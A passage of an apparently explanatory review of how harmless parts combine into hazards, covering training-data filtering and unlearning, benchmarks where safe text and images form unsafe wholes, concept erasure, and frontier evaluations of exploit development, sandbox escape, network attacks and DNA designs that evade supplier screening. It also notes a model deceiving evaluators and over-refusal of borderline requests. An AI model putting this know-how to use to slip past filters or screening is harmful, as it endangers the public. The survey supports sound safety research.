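Some tendencies depend on knowledge, so the line between the two is not always clear. For example, a model that tries to deceive its evaluators may need to know how evaluations work. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) draw a slightly different distinction in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, judging that filtering works better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours.

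### Keeping two kinds of data apart

At least one policy is explicitly based on the possibility that models combine what they learn. In April 2024, the child-protection nonprofit Thorn and the nonprofit All Tech Is Human published child-safety principles for developers of generative AI. They noted that some models could combine adult sexual content with innocent depictions of children to produce abusive material. They therefore advised developers not only to remove known abuse material from training data but also to keep depictions of children separate from adult sexual content.

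Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI committed to the principles at their launch. The commitments are voluntary, and most of what the public knows about compliance comes from the companies' own reports.

### The tiger and the zebra

Developers can also try to remove knowledge from a trained model, a process called unlearning. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) argues that even perfect unlearning cannot reliably prevent misuse. The argument also applies to filtering, because the paper defines perfect unlearning as producing a model equivalent to one that never saw the material.

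They illustrate it with a model that knows six basic features and three animals:

| Animal | Definition |
|---|---|
| Cat | has an ear, an eye and a tail |
| Tiger | is a cat, big and striped |
| Zebra | is big, striped and gallops |

Suppose knowledge of tigers is forbidden. The developer can delete the concept of a tiger but has to keep all of a tiger's features, because the model needs them for cats and zebras. A user can then explain in the prompt that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter a model's inputs and outputs while people are using it.

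*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes knowledge as fairly localised, whereas a capability draws on many pieces of knowledge, possibly from different fields. A model that has lost a particular piece of dangerous knowledge might therefore rebuild the capability from basic chemistry or programming. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) considers removing all school chemistry as well, but calls this overbroad.

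The tiger example is less damaging to filtering than it looks, because the user had to put back what the developer deleted. Each of the six features can be present or absent, which gives 64 combinations, and nothing about the features indicates which combination is forbidden. The user can supply that information for a tiger in one sentence, but explaining a difficult laboratory technique might take a textbook and several failed experiments, and someone who can supply all of that has less need of the model.

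In the example, the developer also has nothing useful to remove, because a tiger shares every feature with a cat or a zebra. But a real hazard may require an ingredient that has few other uses.

Shumailov and colleagues also describe a harder case, in which the user gives only the properties of the forbidden thing and the model works out how to make it. Success depends on how well the model reasons, so the objection becomes more serious as models improve. Rathi and Radford's models were far from able to do this. They kept most of their biology knowledge but could not use it to answer even multiple-choice medical questions.

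Filtering cannot be mathematically proven to prevent hazardous capabilities. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) points out that complete filtering guarantees that a model has learned nothing from the excluded documents, but that harmless data may still help it perform the harmful task.

### Larger models and stronger reasoners

The trend with model size is encouraging so far. Filtering had a larger effect on larger models in both Rathi and Radford's experiments and the protein study. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) tests an alternative that confines restricted knowledge to removable parts of a model. Its results were close to those of filtering across a range of model sizes. Maiwald and colleagues report the same trend with size in models of up to 5 billion parameters.

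But the gap in the protein study widened because the unfiltered models improved faster, not because the filtered ones got worse. A developer deciding whether a filtered model is safe to release needs to know what that model can do, which the gap doesn't measure. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could also reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses, or from a few more that a search tool adds to its prompt.

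The evidence on how hard filtering is to undo is also mixed. Rathi and Radford's larger language models needed less further training, as a share of their original training, to recover the missing knowledge than the smaller ones did, while the larger protein models needed more.

None of these experiments tested a filtered model that had learned to reason at length. This is a serious gap, because reinforcement learning on harmless tasks can teach a model to combine skills, and models combine facts much better when they can write out their reasoning. A more direct test would train a filtered model extensively on harmless reasoning problems, then question it about the removed subject with no limit on its reasoning and no search tool. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists as an open question whether unsafe capabilities can emerge in practice from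 data that passed a filter. Some leading developers say that they filter their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had given precise details of what they removed or how they evaluated the result, so their models provide little public evidence.

How well the results carry over probably depends on the subject. Filtering may continue to work for much of the detailed knowledge in biology, because better reasoning cannot easily replace laboratory measurements. It may work less well for computer intrusion, because developers want to keep the ordinary programming skills that intrusion draws on, and a model with access to a computer can test its own ideas by running code. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* names offensive hacking as a capability that filtering may be unable to limit, because it is so closely intertwined with defensive work.

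If a model has to work out the missing knowledge, its developer also has more chances to notice that it is doing so. Rathi and Radford expect that even a very capable filtered model would have to reason at length in writing about a subject missing from its training data. A monitor would then have much more text to examine than if the model had recalled the answer. This helps only while the developer controls access to the model, since someone who has downloaded it can run it without a monitor.

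## Tests in which safe inputs form an unsafe whole

Pairing text with pictures is the most direct way to test whether safety checks miss hazardous combinations. *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* (2025) gives the example of "Love the way you smell today", a compliment that becomes an insult when printed over a photograph of a skunk.

In 2020, Facebook AI published a dataset of more than 10,000 memes, many of them hateful only because of how the picture and caption combine. For some of the hateful memes, the dataset also includes "benign confounders", which *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (2020) defines as minimal changes to the picture or text that make the meme harmless. For example, replacing a picture of a skunk with one of a rose leaves the same caption in one hateful meme and one harmless one, so a classifier that uses only captions must get one of them wrong. Likewise,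 when only the caption changes, a classifier that uses only pictures must get one of the two memes wrong.

According to *A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes* (2020), 40% of the test memes were hateful only when their image and text were combined, 10% were hateful because of the image or text alone, 40% were benign confounders and 10% were unrelated harmless memes. Always guessing "hateful" would score 50%. According to *Detecting Hate Speech in Memes Using Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches* (2020), the best methods at the time scored 64.73%, well below humans.

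### Fifty-one pairs of harmless things

The TwoHamsters benchmark, introduced by Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) in *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe*, tests models that make pictures, while the memes tested models that judge them. It is named after hamsters because they are so solitary that two forced to live together will fight to the death.

To find hazardous pairs, the researchers had a language model play people of different ages, faiths, races, genders and occupations, and suggest things that are harmless alone but harmful together. Experts kept 51 pairs, such as a syringe and white powder, or a child and a wine bottle. The largest groups are about hate speech (14 pairs) and violence (12).

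Another language model wrote about 100,000 prompts, some for the pairs and some for the single concepts. Programs removed near-duplicates and prompts for which FLUX.1, a leading image generator, had not clearly drawn the intended concepts. Three annotators then checked FLUX.1's pictures for the remaining 20,000 prompts and kept 5,851 prompts for pairs and 11,702 for single concepts. The annotators' agreement was 0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

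The researchers annotated the pictures themselves, each reviewing about 20,000, mostly as thumbnails. Some of their choices imply a very strict policy. The unsafe pairs include a sandstorm and a city, garbage and a city, and flames and Notre-Dame, all of which newspapers have good reason to show.

The researchers also told the language model to write prompts in which the two concepts interact to convey the harmful meaning, so a prompt may describe the whole harmful scene in harmless words. The benchmark therefore measures how generators respond when a user asks for a harmful combination, not how often they produce one by accident.

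### Why better image generators do worse

A generator can avoid an unsafe picture by drawing the pair in a harmless way, or by failing to draw one of the two things. Zhang, Liang and colleagues separated these cases by measuring how often a generator drew both concepts, how often it drew an unsafe combination, and what share of the pictures with both concepts were unsafe. They tested ten generators that work from text alone and three that also accept pictures. These are some of the results for text prompts:

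| Generator | Drew both concepts | Drew an unsafe combination | Unsafe share of pictures with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 49% | 41% | 85% |
| SDXL | 77% | 72% | 93% |
| GPT-image-2 | 88% | 84% | 96% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 93% | 91% | 97% |
| FLUX.1 | 99% | 98% | 99% |

Stable Diffusion 1.4, the oldest model in the table, avoided an unsafe combination 59% of the time. But in 51% of cases it had failed to draw both things, and in only about 7% did it draw both in a harmless way. The newer generators produce unsafe combinations more often mainly because they are better at drawing what the prompt asks for. A safety test that ignored this difference would give models higher scores for failing to follow the prompt.

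FLUX.1's score is nearly perfect partly because the researchers kept only prompts for which it had already drawn the right concepts and annotators had judged the picture unsafe. But even without FLUX.1, the trend appears among the other generators.

The last column may also be too high because the researchers judged the pictures with an automatic detector that they had trained on TwoHamsters. Nearly all the prompts in the benchmark ask for either an unsafe pair or a single concept, so a detector could do well by calling every picture with both concepts unsafe. That would push the last column towards 100% whether or not the pictures were unsafe. But the detector judged 27% of the pictures with both concepts to be safe when the researchers gave GPT-image-2 a picture of one concept and asked it to add the other.

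The detector's scores had a correlation of 0.83 with human ratings on pictures from TwoHamsters, but only 0.49 on unfamiliar combinations from another dataset, where they accounted for about a quarter of the variation in ratings.

### Filters that judge the whole picture

Many image services run a filter on the prompt, the finished picture or both. Zhang, Liang and colleagues tested seven filters and one combination of two filters on unsafe pictures from FLUX.1 and on safe pictures. They did not report how often each filter flagged safe pictures, but their accuracy and precision figures imply the rates in the last column:

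| Filter | What it reads | Unsafe cases caught | Safe cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's safety filter | picture | 0% | about 0% |
| PerspectiveVision | picture | 25% | about 1% |
| LLaVA-Guard | picture | 47% | about 1% |
| Q16 | picture | 53% | about 1% |
| NSFW-T | prompt | 83% | about 35% |
| NSFW-T and Q16 together | both | 92% | about 35% |

These filters all process a whole picture or a whole prompt, so seeing only one part cannot explain their failures. The filters that did worst check for explicit content such as nudity, which most of the pictures do not contain. The results support the weak reading of the compositional argument, that today's checks miss some hazardous combinations, but they don't show that such misses are unavoidable.

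The two filters together seem to close most of the gap, but they also flag about a third of the safe cases. This problem is easy to miss because the test set had more than ten unsafe pictures for every safe one. If one request in 100 were unsafe, only about one flagged request in 40 would actually be unsafe. A service that blocked every flagged request would reject a large share of legitimate requests.

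Picture filters work better after training on examples of unsafe combinations. The researchers trained two filters on half of the TwoHamsters samples and tested them on the other half, which contained the same pairs in different pictures. The share of unsafe pictures caught rose from 21% to 91% for MultiHeaded and from 25% to 85% for PerspectiveVision. When tested only on pairs absent from this training, they caught 68% and 70%, respectively.

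After training, the filters caught about three times as many new pairs as before, although Zhang, Liang and colleagues emphasise the drop on these pairs. The filters must therefore have learned something more general than a list of pairs. Some of this generalisation may be fairly easy, because several pairs share a member, such as flames or a child, so a new pair could contain a familiar concept. MultiHeaded also became less precise, and its reported scores imply that about half of its alarms on new pairs were false.

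### Erasing a concept or a combination

Developers can also change the generator itself through concept erasure, which adjusts a model so that it no longer draws a chosen thing, such as a real person's face or an artist's style. Recent work such as *VisualErase* (2026) still describes the task as removing a "designated concept" while preserving everything else. When two concepts are hazardous only in combination, erasing either one also prevents harmless images, such as pictures of children at school.

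Zhang, Liang and colleagues applied nine methods to SDXL, using the ten pairs with the most prompts. KSCU, the most effective, reduced the share of prompts that produced an unsafe combination from 77% to 55%. Most of this reduction occurred because SDXL drew both concepts less often, 61% of the time instead of 81%. KSCU also reduced how often the model drew unrelated pairs correctly, from 89% to 71%. Another method, RECE, was worse in both respects, with 68% unsafe combinations and 67% success on unrelated pairs. In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) also showed that erasing one concept has side effects.

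A better target would be the combination. Nie, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing Concept Combinations from Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, developed a method called COGFD that tries to erase a combination and keep its parts. The user names one combination, such as kids drinking wine. Two language-model agents, one proposing and one reviewing, expand it into others with the same theme, such as boys drinking beer. Further training then adjusts the generator to reduce

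L = α e^(−D(m)) + (1 − α) e^(D(c₁) + … + D(cₖ))

Here m is the combination, c₁ to cₖ are its parts, and D measures how much the adjusted model's response to a prompt differs from the original model's. The weight α, between 0 and 1, balances the two terms. The first term falls as the model's response to the combination changes, and the second rises if its responses to the parts change.

The generator makes a picture by removing noise in many steps, and the main shapes form before the details. Nie and colleagues therefore changed its behaviour only in the early steps. In one test, the score for how well pictures matched the erased combinations fell from 33.1 to 22.4, while the score for the separate parts fell only from 31.4 to 29.8. When they changed the last quarter of the steps instead, the score for the combinations fell only to 31.0.

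In another experiment, they erased pairings of an object and a painting style, such as a cat in a sketch style, until the generator produced neither the object nor the style in response to that pairing. They then asked for the same object in other styles, and for other objects in the same style:

| Method | Same object, new style: object correct | Same style, new object: style correct |
|---|---|---|
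| No erasure | 99% | 99% |
| COGFD | 94% | 92% |
| SALUN | 92% | 43% |
| UCE | 87% | 73% |
| CA | 81% | 72% |
| FMN | 69% | 90% |
| ESD | 48% | 41% |

Most of the other methods removed the pairing by damaging the object, the style or both, while COGFD kept both nearly intact. Nie and colleagues also erased one combination from each of ten harmful themes and tested 99 others with the same theme. On every theme, human judges found fewer inappropriate pictures with COGFD than with any other method.

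COGFD did less well on TwoHamsters. It reduced unsafe combinations from 77% to 62%, which was no better than some methods designed for single concepts. SDXL still drew single concepts correctly 95% of the time, compared with 96% before, but its success on unrelated pairs fell from 89% to 74%. Zhang, Liang and colleagues note that most erasure methods were developed for older versions of Stable Diffusion and are hard to apply to SDXL, which may explain part of the difference.

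Erasing a combination can preserve the harmless uses of its parts, but the developer still has to know which combinations are hazardous. Once someone has named a theme such as underage drinking, a language model can find variations on it. The method would not alert the developer to a theme that nobody had thought of, or to a pairing that had only recently become offensive.

### Offensive pictures and dangerous abilities

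Zhang, Liang and colleagues suggest that image generators draw offensive combinations without representing what makes them offensive. When they looked at which parts of a picture FLUX.1 associated with each word, they found the separate objects but no sign of the harmful relation. They also encoded the pictures with CLIP, a model that represents pictures and text in the same space, and found that the unsafe pictures lay close to pictures of their harmless parts and didn't form a cluster of their own.

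The lack of a separate cluster in the plot is weak evidence that the information is missing. The paper's own detector, which consists of small classifiers on top of a frozen CLIP encoder, recognises unsafe pictures of the 51 pairs well, so a trained classifier can use a difference that such a plot doesn't show.

A dangerous capability is different, because a weapon does harm however anyone interprets it, and drawing a syringe next to white powder does not help anyone make a drug. In TwoHamsters, the user also supplies both parts and describes how they go together, so the generator never has to find a hazardous combination or solve a problem that neither part solves alone. The results are good evidence that image models can combine familiar things into scenes that many filters miss, but they provide almost no evidence about whether a language model could assemble the knowledge for a biological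 weapon.

### Questions about a picture

Tests that pair a picture with a written request come somewhat closer to dangerous capabilities, because the answer may help someone do harm. In *VLSU*, an Apple study, Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues (2026) collected 8,187 such pairs using real photographs. One pairs a photograph of a rooftop with the text "I've always wondered what falling feels like". Experts separately rated each picture, each text and each pair as safe, borderline or unsafe. Borderline content refers to a harmful subject without encouraging harm, as in a history lesson.

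When both parts were unsafe, models classified the pair correctly about 90% of the time. When both parts were safe but the pair was not, they were right only about 20–55% of the time, and guessing among the three ratings would be right 33% of the time. Models were also better at rating the parts than the pairs across the whole benchmark:

| Model | Picture alone | Text alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
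| GPT-4o | 72% | 79% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 81% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 70% | 75% | 61% |

The columns are not perfectly comparable, because the three tasks have different mixes of correct answers. In 34% of the errors on pairs, the model had judged both the picture and the text correctly, so those errors cannot come from misreading either one. In the other two thirds, the model had misjudged at least one of them, so better checks of the parts would also help.

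On a simpler test with only two ratings, the best models had an F1 score of 74.6, a measure that penalises both missed hazards and false alarms. Palaskar and colleagues report 91 for humans, but this slightly overstates human performance because they compared each annotator with a majority vote that included the annotator's own rating. The newest of the 17 models, GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are from 2025, so current models may do considerably better.

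Making a model more cautious doesn't solve the problem. When its instructions stressed being harmless, Gemini 1.5 refused 91% of the unsafe pairs but also 62% of the borderline ones, which it should have answered. When the instructions stressed being helpful, it refused only 10% of the borderline pairs, but only 54% of the unsafe ones.

Models often describe a picture correctly but miss the hazard it creates when combined with a request. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) describes SSU-Bench, which uses pairs of pictures that differ mainly in one detail that changes whether a request is safe. In most cases where a model judged the unsafe version to be safe, it could correctly answer a question about what the picture showed. Strengthening the model's attention to the relevant parts of the picture recovered 32 of 59 missed hazards. This suggests that the model already had much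 of the information but failed to connect it with the request.

High scores on such tests can be misleading too. In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found that a classifier could do well on each of five public benchmarks using only the picture. In one benchmark, each of the 578 pictures had the same label whatever request came with it, so a classifier that memorised the pictures would not need the requests.

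They built a stricter test from groups of four cases. For example, a group might pair pictures of fresh and spoiled food with requests to describe the dish and to help serve it, so that each picture appears with each request. Only serving the spoiled food is unsafe. A classifier given only the picture cannot distinguish the two cases with spoiled food, and one given only the request cannot distinguish the two cases about serving. Either classifier could therefore rank the unsafe case first in at most half the groups.

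A linear probe on the internal state of Qwen3-VL-8B, taken after the model had processed the picture and request together, ranked the unsafe case first in 95.8% of groups. A probe given separate encodings of the picture and the request, which had never interacted inside the model, did so in 93.0%. The second probe probably did almost as well because adding up two readings is enough here, as it was for detecting a nurse warning a thief. It would not be enough if the danger depended on a match, as it did with Dr Hale's green door.

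An auditor can therefore catch some hazardous combinations by combining readings of the separate parts before making a decision. The auditor also needs suitable training examples. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues trained probes on one public benchmark and tested them on another, with a threshold that flagged about 5% of safe cases. These probes caught only 6–14% of the hazards, while probes trained and tested on the same benchmark caught 34–89%. The probes used only the pictures, so a probe that uses both inputs might transfer better.

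## What evaluations of frontier models show

Most of the controlled experiments used small models or harmless subjects, so they don't settle whether a hazardous ability can develop from general ones. Developers and government institutes test the largest models directly for hazardous abilities. These tests don't control training data as the experiments did, but they measure abilities that could cause serious harm.

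### Computer intrusion without special training

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected partners, largely because of the model's skill at breaking into software. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model for this skill. They attribute it to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, and say the same improvements made the model better at fixing software flaws.

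An exploit is a program or input that uses a software flaw to do something the software's owner has not allowed. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, found flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript, but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment, and came partway in another 29 attempts.

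They also ran the models on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash each model could cause. The scale had five levels, from a basic crash to complete control of the program. Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 crashes at the two lowest levels and one at the third. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at the two lowest levels and a handful at the next two, and it took complete control of ten programs.

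Anthropic has given similar but more cautious explanations for later models. It wrote that any cyber skill in Claude Sonnet 5 "likely emerges from its general capabilities", and it used nearly the same words about Claude Opus 5. But general improvement does not raise every skill equally. Opus 5 was better than its predecessors at finding flaws, yet it remained far behind Claude Mythos 5 at exploiting them.

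Mythos Preview discovered a vulnerability that was itself a hazardous combination of two mistakes. It had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. One mistake was a missing check that normally made no difference, and the other was a faulty step that the program normally could not reach. Together, they let an attacker crash the machine remotely. A reviewer who looked at either mistake alone would have had some reason to dismiss it.

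*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the independent research organisation Epoch AI, describes similar reports from Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks. Both companies said that Mythos Preview could chain low-severity flaws into high-severity exploits. In these cases, the harmless parts are in the software under attack, and the model works out how they fit together.

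### Where models fail on the way to an exploit

Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, of Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, built a test called ExploitBench that measures how far a model gets in developing an exploit. It divides the work into 16 capabilities, grouped in five tiers that range from reaching the faulty code to making the program run any code the attacker chooses. Software checks each capability separately. The test uses 41 flaws, all since repaired, in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and many other programs.

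*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that every model compared could reach or trigger the flaws. Only models since Opus 4.6 got further, by gaining some control inside V8's sandbox, which is meant to stop a flaw in V8 from affecting the rest of the browser. On the shared test setup, Mythos Preview was the only model to achieve full code execution, which it did for 21 of the 41 flaws. One other model did so for two flaws using a proprietary harness. An auditor who tested only whether the models could trigger a flaw would have rated them all about the same.

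By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached the maximum score on ExploitBench. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the score may be too high, because the benchmark uses old flaws and Astra may have learned about some of them in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different known flaw and used that.

OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test, which according to its *Path to Astra* (2026) contains 20 serious V8 flaws that became public more recently. noze's article on the launch figures, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives scores of 39.0% for Astra and 11.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The drop from 100% to 39% probably overstates the effect of memory, because the original score takes the best of five attempts at each flaw, while OpenAI describes the new results as rates of full code execution. During the new test, Astra also discovered two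 previously unknown flaws, which it cannot have memorised, and used them in its exploits.

OpenAI's own experts then gave Astra a goal, the source code of some widely used software and ordinary research tools, but no advice. In 29 hours, Astra found several previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an exploit that escaped the sandbox. That version of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the exploit to the public release. It also went from an ordinary user's account to full control of an operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability.

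Irregular, a security company that tested Astra separately, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the company's seven hardest challenges. These results do not necessarily conflict with OpenAI's, because the two sets of tests used different targets and OpenAI allowed web access and up to 64 copies of the model working together.

### Single skills and whole attacks

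The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compares tests of single cyber skills with simulations of complete attacks. In the single-skill tests, a model has to find and exploit a weakness to retrieve hidden text. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

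The main simulation is a 32-step attack on a company's network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. No model had completed it before, and the next best, Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports later tests of a newer version of Mythos Preview. This version succeeded every time on the six longest single-skill tasks, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours. It completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10. The model therefore did not reliably complete full attacks, even though it had perfect scores on long, self-contained tasks.

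Other models have since caught up or gone further. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that the leading US models averaged 28.5 of the 32 steps. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, averaged 17 and completed the attack once in 10 attempts. Irregular has a different set of long attack scenarios, and Epoch AI confirmed with the company that the results are comparable across developers. Together with the scores in OpenAI's system card, they show how quickly performance on whole attacks has risen:

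| Model | Long scenarios completed, average |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 29% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 37% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59% |

Irregular also tested Astra on separate skills. Astra averaged 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, 100% on simulated network attacks and 52% on evading detection. If every scenario required evasion as difficult as in the separate tests, Astra could not complete more than about 52% of them, because it would fail whenever evasion failed. It completed 59%, which suggests that some scenarios require less skill at evasion. An auditor can use scores on separate skills to predict success at a whole attack only if they know which skills the attack needs and how difficult those skills are in that setting.

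Anthropic has reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across its cyber tests. The company released another version in November 2026. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the two names refer to one underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos.

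The simulations are easier than real attacks in some respects. The simulated networks have no staff defending them, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks if it were given access to them.

### Were the parts harmless?

These results show that a model can acquire a hazardous ability that its developer did not specifically train, but not that the model built the ability from harmless parts. Anthropic trained Mythos Preview partly on public information from the internet, and public writing about computer security includes detailed accounts of past flaws and how people exploited them. A model that learns from such material starts with some hazardous knowledge, as Astra did when it recalled a known V8 flaw.

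Mythos Preview seems to have gone beyond what it had read. For one ExploitBench flaw, the known exploits worked only some of the time, and the model wrote one that worked almost every time. Lee had privately discussed the same approach with someone who had written an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex. Lee says there was no public information about the technique. The model's discoveries of unknown flaws also suggest that it went beyond its training data, because no training document could have described them.

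This is much stronger evidence for the second step of the compositional argument, that models can form new combinations, than for the third, that a combination can be hazardous when none of its parts is. Testing the third step properly would require a similarly capable model that had never read about attacking software. Even then, the result would be hard to interpret, because an attacker's skills overlap so much with ordinary programming. O'Brien and colleagues ran a comparable experiment in biology, but with far smaller models.

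The explanation is also Anthropic's judgement of its own model. A model that was "not explicitly trained" in a skill may still have had a great deal of relevant practice. For example, a model that learns to repair programs has to work out how they fail, and it can practise this extensively because a computer can check many of its answers automatically.

### New ability or better reliability?

Mythos Preview may only have become more reliable at each step, without gaining any new ability to combine steps. If the 32 steps in AISI's simulation were independent and equally hard, raising the success rate per step from 96.3% to 98.4% would be enough to double the number of completed attacks, from 3 in 10 attempts to 6 in 10. Each version made only ten attempts, so the difference could also be partly luck.

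The crash tests fit this explanation too. Mythos Preview caused a little more than twice as many crashes as Opus 4.6 at the lowest levels, but its advantage was much larger at the highest. ExploitBench fits less well, because the weaker models tended to stop at the same place. Several could gain some control inside V8's sandbox, but only Mythos Preview could reliably get out of it. If the models had been a little unreliable at every step, their results should have tailed off more evenly, so escaping the sandbox looks like a specific skill the others lacked.

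The hazard is the same whether a model gains a missing skill or gradually becomes more reliable, but gaining a skill is harder to forecast because the developer has to know which skill to watch.

The amount of computation a model can use also affects the results. AISI's paper on the simulations, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Performance rose steadily each time the computation allowed per attempt was multiplied, with no sign of levelling off. Some of one model's apparent advantage over another may therefore come from using more computation, and a test that allows little computation may understate what a wealthy attacker could do.

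Epoch AI questions how large the jump was. It combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of them about developing exploits, into a single index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploit development, but that its advantage in finding flaws is less clear.

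After Mythos Preview's release, the number of serious flaws reported by 21 large organisations rose to 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million of free use, so the number may have risen partly because they were searching harder. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, heavily checked data-transfer software whose maintainers had already used several other AI tools.

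So the clearest improvement was in turning flaws into exploits, which depends heavily on combining intermediate results. Cheng and colleagues write that in its internal tests, Anthropic was most concerned that Mythos Preview could both create the building blocks of an attack and join them into a complete one.

### Stages and whole protocols in biology

In biology, developers cannot let a model carry out a complete attack in a simulation and check the result automatically. They use questions, computer tasks and written plans instead. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview includes tests of separate kinds of knowledge as well as a test of a complete laboratory protocol, and the results differ considerably:

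| Test | Mythos Preview's result | Result that Anthropic considers notable |
|---|---|---|
| Virology questions with images | 57% | 22%, the experts' average |
| Two long automated virology tasks | 0.81 and 0.94 | above 0.80 |
| Complete written protocol | 4.3 critical failures out of 18 | fewer than 1.8 |

In the last test, 12 biologists with doctorates but no weapons experience each spent up to 16 hours using the model to write a protocol for a difficult virology procedure. Graders checked 18 points where a mistake would make the procedure fail. People who used Opus 4.6 had averaged 6.6 such failures, so the newer model helped. But no protocol was complete, and the best had two critical failures. Working alone, the model averaged 4.0 critical failures.

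An average of 4.3 failures means the protocols passed about 76% of the 18 critical points. If the points were independent and equally difficult, fewer than one protocol in a hundred would pass all of them. Even at Anthropic's mark of 1.8 failures, only about 15% would. Anthropic also notes that even a perfect protocol would be hard to carry out in a laboratory.

In another automated test from the same system card, the model had to design DNA fragments that would both assemble correctly and pass the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. Mythos Preview produced designs that met one requirement or the other, but could not reliably meet both. If the two requirements had been scored separately, the model might have appeared to have both abilities.

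Experts who questioned Mythos Preview found it most useful for bringing together research from different fields, which it could do in one session instead of weeks. Several said it helped most where the user knew least, although one noted that people are also worst at spotting errors outside their own field. The model could supply many parts of a plan but was poor at judging which ideas would work. It tended to propose needlessly complicated plans and often built on a user's mistaken assumption without challenging it.

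OpenAI's automated biology tests for Astra mostly measure separate capabilities. OpenAI expects practical laboratory skill, especially finding out why an experiment has failed, to be one of the main obstacles for a novice, so it tests that skill in four ways. Because Astra refuses some of the questions, OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a success:

| What the test covers | Score | Score with refusals as successes | OpenAI's threshold |
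|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems, some with images | 56% | 63% | 31% |
| Errors in published protocols | 41% | 45% | 54% |
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | 63% | 90% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 48% | 63% | 36% |

Astra passed three of the four thresholds, one of them only because of the adjustment for refusals. OpenAI treats the model as able to give a novice meaningful help with known threats, but calls this a precaution and says laboratory studies might change its conclusion. Astra fell below the threshold on all four of the other tests, which concern the design of new biological agents and include tasks such as predicting how changes to a protein will affect its function.

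OpenAI looks for bottlenecks, meaning skills a project requires, much as nuclear inspectors track fissile material. A model that fails a bottleneck test cannot complete the project alone, but passing is much less informative because another step may still stop the project. This reasoning does not hold if the chosen skill is unnecessary or the user can supply it.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, tested Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on both knowledge questions and longer tasks. On two of the four question sets, Astra did about as well as Sol or worse. But in rebuilding biological AI models from published papers, a version of Astra without safety training reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for Sol. An auditor who relied on those two question sets would have missed this improvement.

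SecureBio also used a newer test of DNA screening. Astra's average score was almost the same as Sol's, but Astra produced the first answer to receive full marks on both criteria. The experts who reviewed that answer had doubts about its efficiency and reliability, so it is uncertain whether the design would work in practice.

*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina and colleagues, 2022) describes software that proposed possible drug molecules and used toxicity predictions to avoid harmful ones. For a conference on the misuse of new technology, the researchers made toxicity the goal instead. In less than six hours, the software proposed about 40,000 molecules that met their criteria, including a known nerve agent, though nobody made the molecules. Both the generator and the toxicity predictions had ordinary medical uses, so separate reviews might well have approved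 them. But people decided how to combine them, so the case provides little evidence about whether a model would find such a combination itself.

### What each kind of test misses

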